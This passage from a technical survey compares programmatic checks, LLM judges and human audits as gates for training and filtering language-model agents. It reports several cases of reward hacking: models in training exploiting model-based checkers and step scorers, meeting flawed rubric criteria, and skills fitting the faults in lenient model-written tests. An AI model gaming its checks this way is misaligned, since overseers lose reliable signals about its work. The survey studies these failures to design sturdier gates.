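If the errors were random, all four judges should have helped, because *J* is positive for each. But Qwen3-1.7B did harm, even though its *J* was well above the 0.3 at which Rad and colleagues still saw progress. Its errors may have favoured a certain kind of wrong answer, as Yan and colleagues suggest when they blame biased rewards. Its *J* may also have been lower on answers given during training than on the benchmark. Either way, 81% accuracy was not enough here. No judge in the table scored between 81% and 92%, so the experiment doesn't show where in that range judges start to help, and the threshold could differ for another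 model or type of task.

Above a certain level, extra accuracy in a judge or verifier may do little to improve the trained model. According to Gupta and Joshi, the trained verifier xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify's rules on fixed answers, but using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. A less accurate judge can even be better for training. One that worked through a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on the benchmark RewardBench, but it trained better models.

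Huang and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with three different checks: rules alone, rules backed up by a small general model, and rules backed up by the same model after extra training had made it more accurate at judging a fixed set of answers.

| Gate | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | 55.0% |
| Rules and the general model | 57.3% |
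| Rules and the model trained to check answers | 55.6% |

The more accurate checker led to a worse result because the model in training learned to exploit it. Rewards kept rising, but GPT-4o's grades for the same answers showed no such improvement. The table uses the best version of the model from each run, so it leaves out any later damage. The researchers saw no exploitation when they used a checker that returns only a verdict, without written reasoning. This fits their earlier test with worthless answers, in which such checkers were much harder to fool.

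When a judge scores answers against a rubric, either the judge or the criteria can be at fault. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly awarded criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, this share didn't rise, but judges without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of the prompts. The model had learned to meet criteria that left out something important, a problem that a better judge can't correct.

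### When models improve without useful rewards

A model may improve during training even if the gate's decisions are unrelated to correctness. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. *J* is zero for random rewards, so the theory predicts no progress. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse in the same experiment, and most of Qwen's gains disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

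Researchers disagree about why random rewards improve Qwen models. One explanation is that a detail of the training method strengthens habits the model already has, such as solving problems in the style of a computer program, which happens to help Qwen. Another is that the benchmark was already in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. A third is that strong models in general can gain from random rewards, since a later study also found gains outside the Qwen family.

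This problem affects much of the evidence about gates and training. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. Most involve mathematics, the models rarely have more than 32 billion parameters, and several important results rest on a single run. The review found no studies that used rewards to train agents on long tasks and measured the effect of the gate's errors. For web and computer-use agents, the closest evidence comes from filtered trajectories such as those in *From Procedures to Permissions*, which also used Qwen models.

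Gupta and Joshi recommend training a comparison model with random rewards, then testing it and the model trained with the gate on problems published after the base model was released. If the comparison model improves almost as much, the gate accounts for little of the gain.

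## Combining programs, judges and human audits

A developer who has both a program and a judge can require both to accept a candidate, or can accept it if either one does. Let *R*₁ and *F*₁ be the program's recall and false positive rate, and *R*₂ and *F*₂ the judge's. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are:

| Rule | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both must accept (series) | *R*₁*R*₂ | *F*₁*F*₂ |
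| Either may accept (parallel) | 1 − (1 − *R*₁)(1 − *R*₂) | 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂) |

Requiring work to pass both a programmatic check and a judge, as HASP does with its execution gate and its teacher's review, lets in less bad work but also rejects more good work than accepting work that passes either one.

Errors are rarely independent. If the two gates' verdicts on bad candidates have a correlation of *φ*, the chance that both accept a bad candidate is

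*F*₁*F*₂ + *φ*√(*F*₁(1 − *F*₁)*F*₂(1 − *F*₂)),

and the same formula with *R* in place of *F* applies to good candidates. The next table uses the rates of the official web rules and the GPT-4o judge from AgentRewardBench, with 300 good candidates among 1,000. The rows with shared errors assume a *φ* of 0.39, the average that Kohli measured between judges. A program and a judge may well share fewer errors than two judges do.

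| Gate | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 168 | 32 | 84% |
| Judge alone | 249 | 108 | 70% |
| Both, independent errors | 139 | 5 | 97% |
| Both, shared errors | 161 | 26 | 86% |
| Either, independent errors | 278 | 135 | 67% |
| Either, shared errors | 256 | 114 | 69% |

If the judge's errors are independent of the rules' errors, adding the judge removes most of the bad trajectories that the rules let through. Adding it raises precision by only two points if the two share errors. A second check therefore helps most when it uses different evidence from the first.

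The order in which the rules and the judge run affects the number of judge calls but not which trajectories are accepted. If both must accept a trajectory, the developer can run the rules first and call the judge only on the 200 trajectories that pass. If acceptance by either is enough, the developer has to call the judge on the other 800.

### A model that reviews a program's rejections

Accepting an answer when either a program or a language model approves it suits mathematics, where answer-matching rules almost never accept a wrong answer but reject many right ones. The program first compares the answer with the reference and accepts any match. If they don't match, a language model makes the same comparison, and its verdict is final.

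Gupta and Joshi describe a version called TinyV, which uses a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Used as a training reward, it raised the trained model's scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points over the rules alone and made each training step 6% longer. Huang and colleagues tested the hybrid of rules and a small general model, which gained 2.3 points but made training take 25.7% longer. The studies used different set-ups, so the difference in time may have little to do with the reviewing models.

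TinyV doesn't report how often its model accepts wrong answers. This matters because the model reviews only answers the rules rejected, many of which are wrong. Suppose it accepts 86% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 385 of 1,000 rejected answers are right, about the share in the audit of 226,000 rejections described earlier, it accepts 331 right answers and 62 wrong ones. If only 100 are right, it accepts 86 right answers and 90 wrong ones. The model can therefore do more harm than good if the rules are already accurate or the problems are so hard that most answers are wrong.

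Another method makes fewer model calls by sending only about 10% of the program's rejections to the model. It uses the results to estimate the program's false negative rate, then uses that estimate to correct the learning signal for every answer. In a test with a checker that rejected right answers because of their format, this raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction failed when the stored references were wrong in ways that matched the model's mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

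The model can also be used only for questions on which the program rejects every answer. GRPO gets no training signal from these questions, but a model that scores individual reasoning steps can provide one. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models in training learned to exploit such a scorer when it provided the main reward, but not when the researchers used it only for these questions.

### Programs for fixed conditions, a judge for the rest

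Not every requirement is easy to express in code. For a shopping skill, a program can check that the order contains one item and costs less than $50, while a judge decides whether the item suits a beginner. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly for agents that do simulated household tasks or shop online.

Each skill in their library has written instructions and, once a model has drafted them, criteria that a program can check. If criterion *i* has weight *wᵢ*, and *mᵢ* is 1 when an attempt meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the attempt's score is

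*q* = Σ*wᵢmᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*.

An attempt passes if its score *q* is at least 0.7 and it meets every criterion marked as hard. An attempt that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria scores 0.9 but still fails if the tenth is hard. The program reads the agent's actions and the environment's responses but not the agent's reasoning, so an action the agent planned but didn't take can't count.

The judge decides which stored skills suit the current task. A search finds skills with similar descriptions, and programs remove those whose stated conditions don't fit. The judge then labels each skill as applicable, not applicable or uncertain, and the system drops a skill only if the judge is at least 80% confident that it doesn't apply. In training, this removed 29.6% of the skills the search had found.

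On ALFWorld, the household benchmark, the agent succeeded on 71.9% of tasks with the search alone, 89.1% with the programs added and 95.3% with the judge as well. These percentages match 46, 57 and 61 successes out of 64, the size of the validation batch that Ma and colleagues list. If the results came from that batch, the judge added four successes, which could easily be chance. The 11 added by the programs are more convincing.

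When the agent fails a task, a model writes a new skill, which the agent can use immediately, without screening by the judge or the programs. Revisions to skills face the strictest check. A model proposes a revision when an attempt passes a skill's criteria but fails the task, or the reverse. A program then applies the old and new criteria to stored attempts and rejects the revision if it makes the criteria worse at predicting success.

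One skill had the agent track how many objects it still needed, but its criteria passed an attempt in which the agent collected only one of two. The revised criteria count distinct objects. Another skill's criteria treated any two identical actions in a row as a loop and so failed a successful attempt. The revised version allows two in a row but not three.

This gate accepted 10 revisions, and the agent succeeded on 95.3% of tasks. Without it, the system made 46 revisions, at least 9 of which made the criteria worse on past attempts, and success fell to 75.0%. The gate's effect was much larger than the judge's. However, the stored attempts include the ones that prompted the revision, so a revision can fit those attempts and fail on new ones. A developer with enough data should set some aside.

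### Tests that a model writes

Skills for office work, data analysis or software often come without any tests, so a model has to write them. Many model-written tests for software repairs were defective, as described earlier. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoSkills*, have the model improve its tests over several rounds:

1. One session of a language model writes a skill and uses it to attempt a task.
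2. A separate session reads the task, the input files and the output, then writes tests. It sees neither the skill nor the reasoning behind it.
3. If a test fails, the second session explains the likely cause, and the first session revises the skill.
4. If every test passes, the benchmark's hidden tests grade a fresh run. They return only a pass or a fail.
5. After a fail, the second session writes stricter tests. The cycle continues until the skill passes the hidden tests or reaches a limit, such as five runs of them.

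With Claude Opus 4.6, an agent using the finished skills passed 71.1% of 85 SkillsBench tasks, compared with 30.6% without skills. Without the model-written tests, the pass rate was 41.1%, about the same as the 42.4% for an agent that only read the background documents. Each comparison comes from a single run.

The 30-point loss mainly shows that detailed feedback helps a model repair a skill. It doesn't measure the value of the tests as a gate, because the version without them still had the hidden tests, which are a far more accurate gate. That version could also revise a skill up to five times, but it had no explanation of what had gone wrong.

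The system's own tests were a poor gate. The system ran the hidden tests only after its own tests had passed, on average 2.4 times per task, or about 204 times in total. Each task stopped at its first pass on the hidden tests, and 75 tasks eventually passed, so only about 37% of these runs succeeded. Hard tasks count several times in this figure, but it is still a reason not to rely on the system's own tests alone.

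On one task, model-written tests made errors in both directions. The agent had to find a planet's orbital period to five decimal places. The tests allowed an error of 1% and accepted an answer that wasn't precise enough. A later version of the tests calculated the period with a cruder method than the agent's, got 3.24158 days instead of 3.24156, and rejected the agent's more accurate answer.

The headline result should also be read cautiously, because the same hidden tests guided the revisions and graded the finished skills. The 75 tasks that passed at least once are 88% of the total, well above the final 71.1%, so some skills evidently passed once and then failed on later runs.

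*OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) removed the hidden tests from the process. Its system searches the web for facts to use in tests, such as the number of rows in a public dataset, and the model-written tests alone determine when a skill is finished. On SkillsBench with the same model, this raised the average score from 25.5% to 43.6%, close to the 44.5% for skills written by people.

They also compared the tests' verdicts with the hidden results on 84 tasks:

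| | Skill succeeded | Skill failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Model-written tests passed** | 33 | 25 |
| **Model-written tests failed** | 8 | 18 |

The tests' recall is 80.5%, but their false positive rate is 58% (25 of 43). Their precision is 56.9%, only eight points higher than accepting everything would give. Yan and colleagues conclude that the tests are good enough to use as the only filter, which these numbers hardly support. They also found that the tests addressed 88.9% of the purposes of the hidden tests in a sample of 15 tasks. But a test can have the right purpose and still accept wrong output, for instance by checking a file's format but not the numbers in it. Twelve of the 25 false positives were near misses, which passed 81% of the hidden tests on average.

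More rounds of revision can make a skill worse. On SocialMaze, a set of social-reasoning tasks, the score was 82.7% with up to three rounds, 79.9% with five and 78.0% with ten. An agent without any skill scored 81.6%, higher than the agents given five or ten rounds. Yan and colleagues think the skills began to fit the faults in the tests. The differences are small and reported without error bars, but a decline is expected when a model keeps revising its work against a lenient check. A developer can limit the number of rounds or keep some tests hidden from the session that writes the skill.

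### Judges with tools

A judge can look for evidence itself if it has tools to open files, query a database or visit a website. To test this, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 516 labelled attempts at 155 tasks for *AJ-Bench*. For tasks with files, databases or office software, they repeated the agent's actions to restore the final state so the judge could inspect it.

Tools raised the average F1 score of GPT-5-mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. But a stronger model can make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 by reading alone, beating GPT-5-mini with tools, although Shi and colleagues write that their judges with tools consistently beat the best judges without them.

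F1 also hides which errors the tools prevented. The table gives DeepSeek's error rates on some of the tasks.

| Task | False positive rate, reading only | With tools | False negative rate, reading only | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth web search | 21% | 36% | 49% | 17% |
| Files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
| Databases | 70% | 57% | 11% | 6% |
| Presentations | 11% | 11% | 54% | 21% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |

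The tools mostly helped DeepSeek recognise good work. It still accepted about half of the failed attempts at file tasks, and it accepted more wrong search results than it did without the tools. Programs that people had checked produced the labels for the file and database tasks, so programs could already judge those tasks. A judge with tools is a poor replacement for a program where one is available.

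On the file tasks, about 56% of DeepSeek's errors with tools came from misreading what a tool returned, and about 37% came from bad reasoning about correct evidence, so missing evidence wasn't the main problem. In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge found the remaining copies and considered the correct reading of the instruction, but accepted the agent's reading as "defensible".

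A judge's procedure for using its tools may therefore matter as much as the tools. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) has a model make ten attempts at a task, such as a financial report, and then check them against the source files. In one session, the model investigates claims on which the attempts differ. In another, it looks for errors in claims that all ten share. In a third, it weighs the evidence, chooses the best attempt and revises it. The model is given written checklists of common errors, such as a growth rate that covers different years from those on its label.

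In one illustration, two reports give a company's revenue as 100 million dollars and a third gives 120 million. The version history shows that the 100 million figure came from a draft, so 120 million is right. The source file also shows that the revenue is in euros. All three reports used dollars, so a vote among them could not have corrected the error.

The table shows average scores on five benchmarks of office and coding work. The same model made the attempts and checked them.

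| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Best method that only reads the attempts | 49.5 | 51.3 |
| Tools without the procedure or checklists | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and revising | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Always choosing the best attempt | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Giving the judge tools alone was hardly better than having it just read the attempts. This is compatible with AJ-Bench, because a judge can get better at judging individual attempts without often changing which of the ten it picks as best. VeriHarness also doesn't check whether the chosen attempt is good enough, so a developer who wants to store the result as a skill would still need a separate pass/fail check.

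Errors that all ten attempts shared were the hardest to find. With Claude Opus 4.8 on one benchmark, 34% of the values on which all ten agreed were wrong. For about 70% of the shared errors it missed, the checker had confirmed a correct step, but the mistake was in a later one. It never rejected a correct shared claim, so looking for these errors did little harm.

### What each check costs

A program is expensive to write and cheap to run, while a judge is the reverse. If a program costs *W* to write and debug and *c*₁ to run, and a judge costs *c*₂ per verdict, the program is cheaper after

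*n* = *W* / (*c*₂ − *c*₁)

candidates. For example, a program that costs $100 to write and almost nothing to run pays for itself after 1,000 candidates if each judge verdict costs 10 cents. It pays for itself much sooner against a judge that makes many model calls per verdict, like the Universal Verifier.

The available figures measure different things, but they give a sense of scale.

| Work | Measured cost |
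|---|---|
| Repairing the tests for 9 of 11 coding tasks, cited by Gupta and Joshi | $3.60 in total |
| Having a small model review rejected answers during training | 6% or 25.7% more time |
| Researching, writing and revising the skills for one task, from Yan and colleagues | about 749,000 tokens and 39 minutes |
| Running an agent five times with the finished skills, from the same study | about 400,000 tokens and 92 minutes |

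At list prices, the last two rows together cost about $21 per task. Generating candidates can cost more than checking them. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, so ten attempts at a task cost about $40 before any verification. Saving a few cents on the gate therefore makes little sense if it means discarding good work.

Human labels take the most time per verdict. If a person needs ten minutes for each trajectory, 200 labels take about 33 hours. People can rarely check everything, so it matters what they check.

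### Where to spend human labels

One good use of human review is to settle disagreements between the gates. In the example at the start of this section, which assumes independent errors, the rules and the judge disagree on 268 of 1,000 trajectories, and about half of those are good. If people decide these cases correctly and the developer also keeps the trajectories that both gates accept, the final set has 278 good trajectories and 5 bad ones, a precision of 98% and a recall of 93%. The review takes about 45 hours.

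With shared errors, there are only 184 disagreements, but the result includes 26 bad trajectories and precision is 91%. Both gates accepted all 26, so reviewing disagreements would not find them. The developer should therefore also label a random sample of what both gates accept. In a sample of 50, about 7 would be bad if the errors are shared as in the example, and only 1 or 2 if they are independent. If many are bad, the developer needs a gate that uses different evidence.

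When a model reviews a program's rejections, the most useful sample for a human audit comes from the rejected answers that the model then accepted, because they include every false positive the model adds. For TinyV, labelling such a sample would show what share of these added acceptances are wrong.

Human auditors can make better use of their time by repairing tests than by labeling candidates, because a repaired test corrects every later verdict on that task and a label corrects only one. In the MBPP experiment described earlier, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the reward that went to wrong programs.

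The choice of which problems to label also matters during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model trained with its own most common answer as the reference. Without outside checks, this kind of training can collapse as the model becomes more confident in its mistakes. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

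Occasional checks are a weak defence once a model has found an exploitable error. In the arithmetic experiments with faulty checkers, using a perfect checker every tenth step meant that training that would have plateaued was only delayed. To prevent a collapse, the researchers had to use the perfect checker every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded. People can't label half of a training run, so they should look for exploitable errors before it starts, for instance by testing the gate with empty answers, false claims of success and iron ore taken from a chest.
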